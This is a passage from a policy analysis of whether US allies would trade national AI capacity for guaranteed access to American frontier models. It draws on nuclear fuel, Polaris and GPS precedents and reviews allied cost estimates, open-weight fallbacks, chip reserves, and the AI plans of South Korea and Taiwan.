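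Overall, guarantees probably do reduce proliferation, but not by trust alone. If Gerzhoy is right, Washington can hold an ally to its side of an AI bargain only if it can take the benefit away. But an ally would want protection against a cutoff, such as a law that guarantees its access or a copy of the model weights on its own machines. The better that protection, the less the ally would have to lose by starting a national AI programme. Under an output cap, the shortage of chips would partly deter such a programme, because even an ally with a perfectly secure guarantee could not easily buy a frontier training cluster.

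### What AI writers have borrowed from nuclear history

Writers on AI have mostly compared chips with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, as governments have tried to do with uranium. Belfield offers his Secure Chips Agreement as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, base their idea of "AI latency" on Japan, which could build a nuclear bomb quickly but has not. They use the term for the ability to build a good-enough national model quickly if foreign access fails.

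O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" comes closest to a bargain over access. Its model is Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), O'Keefe wants participating states to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stay out.

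Atoms for Peace has a mixed record. Brown and Kaplow studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance, which was supposed to satisfy countries' demand for peaceful nuclear technology. According to Gartzke and Kroenig's summary, countries that received certain kinds of help, particularly with making nuclear fuel, became more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Guaranteed AI access could have a similar side effect if it included sites for training AI models on allied soil, since local engineers would learn to run them.

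These writers do not compare AI access with the nuclear umbrella, reactor fuel contracts, Britain's nuclear weapons or Galileo.

### Where AI access differs from an umbrella

A small chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to protect an ally. Suppose an enemy values a successful attack at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A 5% chance of retaliation gives an expected loss of 50, which is more than the attack is worth, so the enemy does not attack. But an AI service is worth much less to a hospital if it is unreliable. Even access that worked 95% of the time would be down for about 18 days a year, which is how long the controls on Fable 5 lasted in June 2026.

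Daily use has the advantage that an ally finds out at once if a service stops. NATO countries have relied on the nuclear umbrella for more than seventy years without learning whether a president would keep the promise, and that uncertainty has probably helped the umbrella survive. An AI guarantee would build up a record that included any failures.

The umbrella is also easier to share than computing power, which has to be divided among its users. The same US weapons deter attacks on many countries, so when Finland joined NATO in 2023, no warheads had to be diverted from Poland's defense. The protection still costs money, because the United States keeps a larger arsenal than it would need to defend only itself.

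The countries under the umbrella, excluding the United States, have roughly 800 million people. Suppose again that a quarter of American compute, or 18% of the world total, answers requests from the 340 million people in the United States. Giving the allies as much per head would take 18% × 800/340, or about 42% of the world's compute. All countries other than the United States and China together hold only 18%. Even if all of that served the allies, they would need another 24%, equal to a third of American compute. American data centres already supply part of this to allied customers. But under a cap, Washington would have to reserve that capacity for them in a shortage, which is a much harder promise to make than admitting one more country to an alliance.

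An ally can also count the American soldiers on its soil, but it might not notice if a provider weakened its AI service. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* warns that allies will not adopt a model if its developer can silently throttle it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts broad access to models below the frontier and more selective access to frontier models, on terms that vary by partner.

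Finally, a nuclear guarantor can protect an ally without reading its government's papers. But a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see what a foreign ministry asks, including questions that reveal how it plans to negotiate with Washington.

### Reactor fuel

Most power reactors need uranium with 2% to 3% of the isotope uranium-235, while natural uranium contains 0.7%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and the same technology can produce material for bombs. In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that sold enrichment to others on a large scale, and it used this position to press customers to accept controls against proliferation.

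In return, the United States signed cooperation agreements that offered foreign countries equitable access to American uranium enrichment, which officials told Congress and other governments meant first come, first served. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the enrichment plants, also had a policy of assuring fuel for a reactor's expected working life, on essentially the same terms as for American utilities.

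In 1973 the commission began requiring buyers to sign long contracts eight years before the first delivery. Buyers whose reactors would need fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. The oil crisis then led several countries to expand nuclear power, and many orders came in. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that signed and pending contracts covered reactors totaling 364,000 megawatts, while the plants could fuel 320,000 at most. The commission suspended new contracts.

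All 15 American requests that were waiting eventually got standard contracts, but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones did. The other 45 received offers conditional on American regulators approving recycled plutonium as a fuel, though Richard Nixon promised to supply them in any case. The commission signed separate provisional contracts for four reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran while American utilities were still waiting, because Nixon had made commitments in the Middle East.

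The commission also dropped its rule of first come, first served during the shortage. Applied strictly, the rule would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted, and Western Europe one of 33. The commission took six contracts from Japan and gave five to France, Germany and Spain and one to Puerto Rico. That was arguably fairer, but Japan had applied early under rules that Washington then changed.

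Congress changed the rules again with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which ended American fuel supplies to India's Tarapur power station. The act also sought more American control over what European countries did with used fuel. They resisted, and from 1980 presidents exempted them one year at a time until a new agreement took effect in 1996. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reported in 1979 that Europeans saw American policy as erratic, disruptive and restrictive, and might turn to suppliers of their own.

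Europe built its own enrichment plants, but only partly because Washington had let it down. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, in what became the company Urenco, and France led a second consortium, Eurodif, from 1973. GAO found that these plans were one reason European utilities showed little interest in long American contracts before the rush of orders. In July 1974 a British minister told Parliament that the European Communities had adopted a resolution on providing their own enrichment capacity (Hansard, 1974). Eurodif's large plant in southern France began production in 1979.

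American policy probably sped up the loss of the US monopoly on uranium enrichment. GAO thought that the end of long-term contracting might have encouraged foreign suppliers, and *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986) concluded more firmly that US policies had hastened the loss. But a later GAO study listed technology, economics and politics among the influences on customers, with disagreements over proliferation policy as only one factor. Washington's influence over other countries' nuclear policies shrank along with the American share of the market. When the US government's last old enrichment plant closed in 2013, the only large commercial plant left in the country belonged to Urenco.

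### Britain's bomb and Polaris

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bomb. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full nuclear collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Few in Congress knew about the agreement. American officials could not find their copy for years, apparently because somebody had filed it with naval papers.

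Britain decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb alone, tested one in October 1952, and then developed a hydrogen bomb. British ministers wanted these weapons partly for protection and partly to gain enough influence to restrain the United States, which they feared might start a war in Asia or attack the Soviet Union first. Sukin quotes the Marquess of Salisbury, a senior minister, who worried that Britain could not influence Washington without such weapons.

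Britain's work on its own weapons unexpectedly helped it get closer nuclear cooperation with the United States. In 1958 Congress allowed the closest cooperation only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, and only Britain qualified. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had also made the US government keener on help from its allies. But an ally that had trusted the wartime promise and built nothing would have received much less cooperation.

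Britain learned that an American supplier can let a customer down unintentionally. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own Blue Streak missile and planned to buy Skybolt, which the United States was developing. The Kennedy administration dropped Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and failed tests. At a summit in Nassau that December, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. Britain built the submarines and warheads, and its prime minister could order a launch without American permission when supreme national interests were at stake.

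Polaris resembled a local copy of a model's weights with regular updates from the developer. Washington could not have switched off a submarine on patrol, but the missiles would gradually have become unusable without American parts and servicing. Britain accepted that arrangement and kept it for Trident, the missile that replaced Polaris. France built its own missiles as well as its own warheads, and Lanoszka notes that France, unlike Britain, can maintain its arsenal without American technology.

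### GPS and Galileo

In 1983 Ronald Reagan promised that civilians everywhere would be able to use GPS, the American military's satellite navigation system, once it was complete. A 1996 presidential policy confirmed that they would not be charged directly. The armed forces kept the best signal for themselves and deliberately made the civilian one less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal in May 2000.

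European governments approved their own system, Galileo, less than two years after the GPS signal improved. They objected to having aviation, shipping and banking networks depend on a foreign military, and they wanted a European satellite industry. The Pentagon urged NATO allies to reconsider because Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military GPS. The two sides settled this in 2004, when Europe agreed to change one of the signals. Galileo began service in December 2016, after the EU had spent far more than it first planned.

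European governments paid more than €10 billion for a second system even though Washington had kept its promise throughout and GPS was unusually easy to guarantee. An extra GPS user costs nothing, because a receiver only picks up the satellites' signals, and the operator cannot see who is using them. AI access has none of these advantages. But buying the million chips in the earlier illustration of a capped market would cost about $77 billion in a single year, so Europe's willingness to duplicate GPS does not prove that an ally could afford to do the same with AI.

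GPS remained useful to Europeans after they built Galileo. Modern phones use both systems, and when Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, its users fell back on GPS. A shared European system can also exclude a friendly country. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU.

### The closest precedent

| Service | Does the ally use it continuously? | Does one user's share reduce another's? | Can the supplier monitor its use? | Did allies build their own? |
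|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear umbrella | As a deterrent; never in war | Hardly | Does not apply | Britain and France did; others explored it |
| Reactor fuel | Yes | Yes, when plants are full | Partly, through inspections | Yes, in groups |
| Polaris | Yes, on patrol | Only during production | Very little | Submarines and warheads, but not missiles |
| GPS | Yes | No | No | Yes, as a group |
| Frontier AI through an API | Yes | Yes, when chips are short | Often | Still undecided |

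Reactor fuel is the closest comparison to frontier AI and compute. Customers needed it to keep an economy running, one supplier dominated the market, and a fixed number of plants had to supply both American and foreign customers. The US government also had a security reason to control who got what, as it does with AI.

If AI follows the same course, allies with signed contracts will mostly keep their supply in a shortage, while those still negotiating will be served after American customers. A president will make exceptions for countries whose help he needs at the time. Congress may add new conditions after an ally has signed. Allies with enough industry will start building their own supply together before any of this happens, and it will take them most of a decade. CFR reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was already arguing in June that the ban on Fable 5 showed the danger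 of relying on American models.

Depending on American AI would be riskier for a customer than depending on imported reactor fuel in two respects. First, a reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel, and a utility can keep more in storage, while a customer loses a model on American servers as soon as somebody revokes access. Second, enrichment plants stay useful for decades, so a European plant could start years behind the Americans and still win customers, but a national AI model that starts two years behind may never catch up.

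A cap on chip output would make an even bigger difference. Europe responded to the fuel shortage by building more enrichment plants, which left more enrichment for everyone, including Japan. A cap would rule out the same response to a chip shortage. Allies that remember the 1970s would therefore have good reason to demand a fixed share of chips before agreeing to any cap, or to refuse the cap.

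## Could allies build or keep capacity of their own?

No ally could match the best American AI models on its own, and allies probably won't pay what it would cost to do so together. They can afford insurance, though, such as running older or openly available models on machines they control, which could keep essential services going if they lost access to American AI. A cap on chip output would leave room for small insurance measures but would make larger ones look like preparations to break the agreement.

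An ally that accepts American access has no frontier model of its own. It gives up its chance of building one, which for most allies was slim, and some control over the AI it uses. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a developer's choices about training data and behaviour carry over into everything customers build on its model. A company that dislikes those choices can change suppliers, but a citizen cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that depends on a foreign model. The ally's engineers also lose practice at hosting and adapting large models. If they have only ever sent requests to an American server, they would have to learn these skills during a crisis.

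Stanford FSI expects many countries to combine assured access to the best US models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. It adds in its memo that few have worked out which uses need frontier models and for which "good enough" AI would do. That distinction largely determines what the domestic capacity would cost.

### Why one country cannot do it alone

Leicht thinks every country except the United States and China already lacks the capital, energy, chips and talent to compete at the frontier, which keeps advancing. The most ambitious allied projects are meant to match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier.

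Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. They extended past trends to get these figures and warn that the method is rough.

The United States Studies Centre argues that Australia should not try to build its own frontier AI. It notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each invested billions in domestic AI, and none has produced a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. It recommends that Australia instead spend its money on critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data, and lobby Washington for priority access. These cases show that a few billion dollars is not enough. They are weaker evidence of what a much larger sum could buy, because none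 of these countries has spent that much.

Leading allied companies also have much less money to spend on compute than US labs. France's Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so the whole round would cover that rent for less than three months. According to Brookings, Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

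Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, had revenue of $240 million in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). In September Cohere agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. According to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026), the new company will reportedly be worth $20 billion, with €500 million coming from the German retailer Schwarz Group and perhaps another $3 billion from a consortium backed by the Canadian government. Cohere expects to have just over 1,000 employees after the merger, while American frontier developers each have several thousand.

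These companies may do well by serving customers who want control over their data. But Leicht thinks a national champion can harm its country if the government mistakes it for a future frontier developer. Such a project fails slowly, and ministers who have put a few hundred million into it will keep giving it another year to produce results. Meanwhile, they may push their agencies and companies to use weaker tools.

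### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized countries to share the cost of training AI models. Their partnership would have a few core sites, and members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences to use the models. Appointed managers would run the project without needing every government's consent for each decision.

The partnership would begin with public machines such as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, and add the EU's planned gigafactories later. It would bet on research into reasoning and reliability rather than try to match American spending, and it would sell to industries that need AI they can trust and control. The blueprint argues that members would gain skilled people, good datasets and useful infrastructure even if the partnership never reached the frontier.

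The blueprint is optimistic about talent, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have spent their careers at American companies and people from countries that might never join. Citation counts are also a poor guide to who can run a training job on 100,000 chips.

Its cost figures cover one cluster and one training run, but not salaries or the many experiments behind each successful model. It also assumes that members can keep buying American chips. Europe's contribution has been slow to arrive. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened its tender for up to seven gigafactories only in July 2026. According to the same report, the tender came with up to €10 billion of public money, a commitment that had shrunk since the plan was announced 18 months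 earlier.

### What $500 billion would buy

A much larger estimate appeared in June 2026, days after the US government's order shut down Fable 5. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) put the cost of getting a group of democracies to the frontier and keeping them there at roughly $500 billion over four years. He describes the figures as informed guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude.

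| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the allies' existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
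| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht's compute bill is more than ten times the blueprint's price for a leading cluster in 2028 because he includes the chips for experiments, for training after the main run and for the AI agents that do much of a developer's programming. His figure is closer to the cost of running a frontier company, while the blueprint's is closer to the cost of making one model. His staff budget is high because the project could not offer shares that might multiply in value. It would have to pay about 3,000 people in cash and compensate many of them for the shares they gave up to join.

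Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would let Britain, Japan and South Korea join later, as he thinks they would prefer to protect their relations with Washington. Members would commit their money at the start and forfeit it if they left. A company organised like an American AI developer would do the work, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company. He expects a rudimentary model within months of the first clusters opening, and a frontier model about two years after launch if things go well.

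The starting members could afford the cost, which spread over four years is $125 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of their combined economic output. Brookings separately estimates that a joint effort focused on robotics and industrial AI would also need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds could plausibly provide tens of billions. A large new EU borrowing programme would need unanimous agreement among member states and would probably face legal challenges.

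Money would not remove the project's dependence on the United States, which could refuse to sell it chips or coding agents. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which, if Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would restrict the Dutch lithography machines and other supplies that Nvidia needs, giving Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the project. He calls this a very risky bet, partly because the coalition could no longer use the same leverage to secure access to American models.

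Washington might object well before the project bought any chips. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which tells governments that signing the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. That wording is broad enough to cover an allied AI project, though the letter seems aimed at a Chinese-led organisation and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

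### Why Leicht does not expect it to happen

In the months before the shutdown, Leicht advised allies to import AI. In February, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht did not withdraw that advice when he proposed the $500 billion plan, which is meant for a world in which the best models matter enormously and the United States is too erratic to rely on. He thought the events of June had made that world more likely.

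In an interview on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he still preferred a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply what they are good at. He would switch to the joint project if governments wanted to pay for it and Washington either blocked access deals or stopped chips from reaching even allied data centres. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 put new conditions on chips for some foreign data centres, but did not go that far.

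He doubts that any treasury would borrow its share for a speculative venture that has no clear business case and is exposed to pressure from the US and from domestic voters. He also estimated that each six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, bringing it to about $600 billion by December 2026.

guywj worries that such a daunting price will persuade governments to do nothing. He suggests that allies first form a coalition to bargain jointly for access, and turn it into a model-building project only if bargaining fails. Since the politics of holding a coalition together is the hard part of both plans, the cheaper one would be a useful test. The order is sensible, but the test has a cost. If bargaining took two years, the project would be perhaps $400 billion more expensive by Leicht's reckoning, and the Americans might have found other suppliers for whatever the coalition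 had threatened to withhold.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is an ally's cheapest insurance against losing US access. Nobody can take the model back once the ally has downloaded it, and the ally pays only for the chips to run it and the engineers to maintain it.

How useful this is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The table's August figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The rest come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

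| Published | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The later rows measure particular skills, so their worse figures do not show that open models are falling further behind overall. Epoch AI says the four-month gap in May was similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

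Most of these numbers may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. A lag in months also measures only how long ago closed models had the ability that open ones have now. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not show how long an open model would take to reach that score.

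For ordinary work, a lag of six to ten months is tolerable. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks from which Anthropic made its money. A ministry that had already installed and tested such a model could switch to it within a day or so, but one that had built its software around a single American model might need months.

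Cybersecurity is harder. Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Criminals can download that model too, so a hospital that falls back on it would be roughly level with them but still behind a hostile state with a better model.

The best open models are also Chinese, and open releases may not continue. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to them once the models become dangerous enough. An ally would still have the models it had already downloaded, but it would get no newer ones.

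### Secure data centres for essential services

A downloaded model is no use in an emergency without chips to run it. The EU's tender offers a rough guide to the cost. It envisages €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven gigafactories of about 100,000 chips each, which implies a little over €4 billion per site. A guarded national site with a tenth as many chips might therefore cost around €400 million, plus security against foreign spies.

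A site that already ran government services could keep running through a cutoff, and an open model could replace a licensed American one once it became too old. But a country cannot build such a site quickly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht used 18 to 24 months as a realistic benchmark for building a large data centre, and some allies take much longer.

Ten thousand chips would be too few to serve a whole national economy. Ministers would have to decide in advance whether the tax office, the power grid or the air force had priority, and most companies would have to find their own fallback. Some could run small models on ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

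### A shared developer a few months behind

Allies could also keep their own developer that follows some way behind the frontier. Leicht suggested in February that European countries might jointly rely on Mistral for this, but by June he was far more critical of the idea. He argues that a follower working independently spends almost as much as the leaders and never has the best product to sell. A cheaper follower copies what it can see of the leaders' models, partly by training on their answers, and it could no longer do this once Washington restricted access.

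He argues that allies should import American models while they remain available, and that a second-rate model will not help if Washington cuts off access. This overlooks temporary disruptions like those allies faced in 2026, when access stopped for a few weeks or months and then returned. Models from a European developer six months behind would have been adequate for most users during the 18 days of controls on Fable 5. Anthropic's older models were also adequate, but a broader order could have covered those too.

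If the US cut off access, the follower's existing customers would be unaffected. But everyone else would turn to it at once, and a company that has just raised €3 billion does not own enough chips to serve a continent. Governments could pay it to hold spare capacity, but that would cost far more than keeping its model up to date.

Washington might not welcome the follower either, particularly if it released its model weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht said that an open model four months behind the frontier would give American companies only four months to profit from each advance, and security agencies only four months before everyone had the same dangerous abilities.

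### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that Europe would need a permanent laboratory that practised adapting the best open-weight models in order to build a replacement model quickly. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already adapts open-weight models. Participating countries would share datasets and computing power, train people in every stage of model-building, and get their governments used to switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, along the lines of NATO's promise of mutual defence, to avoid arguing about it during an emergency.

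The article gives no total cost for latency. It cites an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for a fully sovereign European system. Latency should cost a small fraction of that because the engineers and chips do useful work in the meantime. Computing power is probably the largest expense.

How fast latency could work depends on the size of the cluster. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the length of a run is

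time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second).

| H100-equivalents | Run the size of DeepSeek V3 (3 × 10²⁴ operations) | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 21 hours | 29 days |

These times leave out preparing the data, failed attempts and the training that follows the main run, which together might take even an experienced team several months. So latency would help little in a three-week interruption, but more in a long dispute, when the copies allies already held were going out of date. It would never produce the best model, and Ward-Jackson and McBride do not claim it would.

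### Insurance under an output cap

The $500 billion project would fare worst. If one Blackwell chip counts as two and a half H100s, the project needs 7.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 14% of the illustrative capped output every year for four years, and nearly three times what the EU would receive in proportion to its existing compute. A cap would probably slow the frontier and make it easier to catch up, but the coalition could not get the chips to do so. Building a rival frontier developer would also defeat the purpose of a bargain in which allies accept access instead.

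If 30 allies each kept a small reserve of 10,000 H100-equivalents for essential services, they would use about 2% of one year's chip output, and less each year after that to replace worn-out chips. Ten reserves of 100,000 would take almost 8%. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy and maintain strategic stocks of chips together, which would let several countries share one reserve as long as they did not all need it at the same time.

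The size of an ally's reserve matters to the other parties because, based on the table of training times, a cluster of 100,000 chips that runs hospital software today could finish a large training run next month. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a government was preparing for an American cutoff or preparing to break the agreement. China might count the reserves of American allies as American and demand the same allowance for its own partners.

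Japan's nuclear industry, the model for AI latency, suggests how governments might accept this. Japan owns enough plutonium for many bombs, but international inspectors account for the material, so other countries would have some warning if it changed course. Inspectors could likewise count chips in declared buildings, but they could not find a file of weights on a hard drive or count the engineers who know how to train a model.

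| Insurance | What inspectors could check | Could a cap allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The chips that run them, but not the files | Yes; a ban on copies would be unenforceable |
| Small secure data centres | The number of chips and the connections between them | Yes, with a size limit for each country |
| Shared developer behind the frontier | The computing power at one declared site | Perhaps, as a single exception for all allies |
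| AI latency | The chips, but not the skills or data | Yes for training people; large clusters would need special terms |
| Joint frontier project | Its clusters, which are too big to hide | Not if allies had promised to forgo one |

A secure data centre is the easiest kind of capacity to check without exposing its secrets. Training a large model normally requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, but a few servers can run one copy of a finished model. An agreement could let an ally keep its reserve in small groups of servers with only slow links between them, and inspectors could confirm this by examining the cables, without reading any government files. This would slow a secret training run but might not prevent one, because researchers are learning to train models across distant sites, a technique Abecassis and colleagues count on to pool Europe's computers.

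The parties could cap the computing that the shared developer uses for training, for example at the amount used to train the leading models 18 months earlier. The cap would rise as the frontier moved, so the developer would stay useful without becoming a rival. A similar clause could govern latent capacity. If the United States withheld access for more than, say, 60 days, the agreement would allow the affected allies to connect their reserves and train a replacement. Washington would then know that a long cutoff would create the competitor it had made the agreement to avoid.

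Neither clause would fit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans large training runs, but allies would also need the clauses less under that treaty. Under a cap that left training legal, an ally would need to settle the size of its reserve and the conditions for using it before signing. If it waited until afterwards, it would have to buy the chips from a fixed supply and persuade suspicious inspectors that it was not planning to leave the agreement.

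## Would allied governments accept access instead of national capacity?

Allied governments would probably accept guaranteed access to American AI, but few would promise to give up their own projects in return. A chip cap would need the consent of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands above all, and all four use American AI while also funding their own. An American guarantee could provide some of what they want from their domestic projects, such as higher productivity and better cyber defence. But they also want new industries, models suited to their languages and history, secrecy, and room to disagree with Washington, which a guarantee could provide only partly or not at all.

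### South Korea

South Korea has the most ambitious plans of the four. Its government intends to spend 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly double this year's amount, and another 4.7 trillion won on a model of its own, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that most of the model money will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and the rest will pay for training data. The state will invest as a shareholder, and participating companies must match its money. Officials want a model that can compete with China's best open ones, which is easier than matching Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

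Even if each chip were as powerful as ten H100s, the cluster would have only a tenth of the computing power of the frontier-scale cluster in the earlier illustration. With the matching funds, the project would have about $7 billion. Leicht estimated that reaching the frontier and staying there would cost $500 billion.

The project starts in March 2027, alongside an older competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and agencies can adapt. How the government will divide the work between them is still uncertain, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The competition's goal was a model with 95% of the performance of the world's best. In August the highest-scoring Korean entry, from the start-up Motif Technologies, got 47 on a composite index, about 75% of Claude Opus's 63, according to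 Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The organisers then eliminated it, apparently because users found it less practical than its rivals.

South Korea has mixed reasons for this spending. In December 2025 the science ministry presented a plan to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. President Lee Jae Myung asked whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or "sovereign AI itself", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. An American guarantee could do a lot for the first goal but very little for the second, and the government is still pursuing both. The 2027 budget is meant to counter low growth and strengthen the country's position in technology, according to Jun (2026), *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*. Lee has also promised to use AI to turn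 the armed forces into a "smart, elite force" (Shin, 2026, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*).

South Korea's plan for a frontier model came soon after the June cutoff, when Samsung, SK Telecom and the state internet security agency lost the access to Mythos they had gained earlier that month (The Korea Times, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, 2026). A science ministry official said that some people had doubted the national model project because good foreign models were available, but that the export controls had made the mood more positive (The Asia Business Daily, *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*). By 20 July the science minister was considering a model as capable as Mythos because he expected a handful of countries to tightly control access to such systems (Yoo, *South Korea weighs frontier AI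 project amid fears of tighter global controls*, 2026), and the project had a budget by October.

Seoul had announced $75 billion for sovereign AI a year before the cutoff, and Chatham House notes that Seoul's lead strategist wanted control of every layer of the technology and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China race. The cutoff is therefore only part of the explanation, but this is still the clearest case of an ally deciding to build more after losing access.

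The South Korean government also wants a domestic AI model for cyber defence, although American models are strongest in that field. In August, two groups of companies, one led by SK Telecom and the other by Naver, were competing for a government contract to build a security model nicknamed "K-Mythos", according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026).

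Some Korean experts take a view closer to the proposed bargain. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told The Korea Times that the country should use its strength in chip-making to become a trusted partner with continued access. He thought it would be extremely hard to replace the leading foreign models with domestic ones. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wanted both international cooperation and domestic capability. Ha's view is closer to what the government is doing, so Washington would find it much easier to persuade Korea to accept access as an addition to its national programme than as a replacement for it.

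### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but spends far less than South Korea on AI of its own. The government has raised 2027 funding for its Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects to NT$40.6 billion (about $1.3 billion), according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan lifts 2027 tech budget, studies new TTA site in BSTP*. It hopes the projects will generate more than NT$15 trillion ($510 billion) in economic value by 2040, as Reuters' *Taiwan plans AI projects to boost economy by $510 billion* (2025) reports.

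Much of Taiwan's AI plan is industrial policy. According to OODAloop's *Taiwan to spend $3 billion turning nation into ‘AI island’*, officials modelled the plan on the ten construction projects that modernised Taiwan in the 1970s, and its research priorities include robotics, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. Cheap access to Claude or GPT would not give Taiwan a photonics industry.

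Taiwanese officials also want models that reflect the island's language and culture. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan's Sovereign AI Push* lists this goal and domestic computing power as the two pillars of the government's approach. Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, is collecting good writing in traditional Chinese characters for training. The collection has more than 3,000 datasets, including archives from the Institute of Taiwan History, and over 1.2 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process (MODA, *Taiwan AI Training Corpus*, 2026). Leading models train on more than ten trillion tokens, so the collection could help adapt an existing model but is much too small to train one from scratch.

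An American guarantee could therefore meet much of the cultural aim, provided it let Taiwan adapt the model, not just query it. Taiwan also needs an American model more than other allies do, because Chinese open-weight models, the usual fallback, tend to follow Beijing's line on Taiwan.

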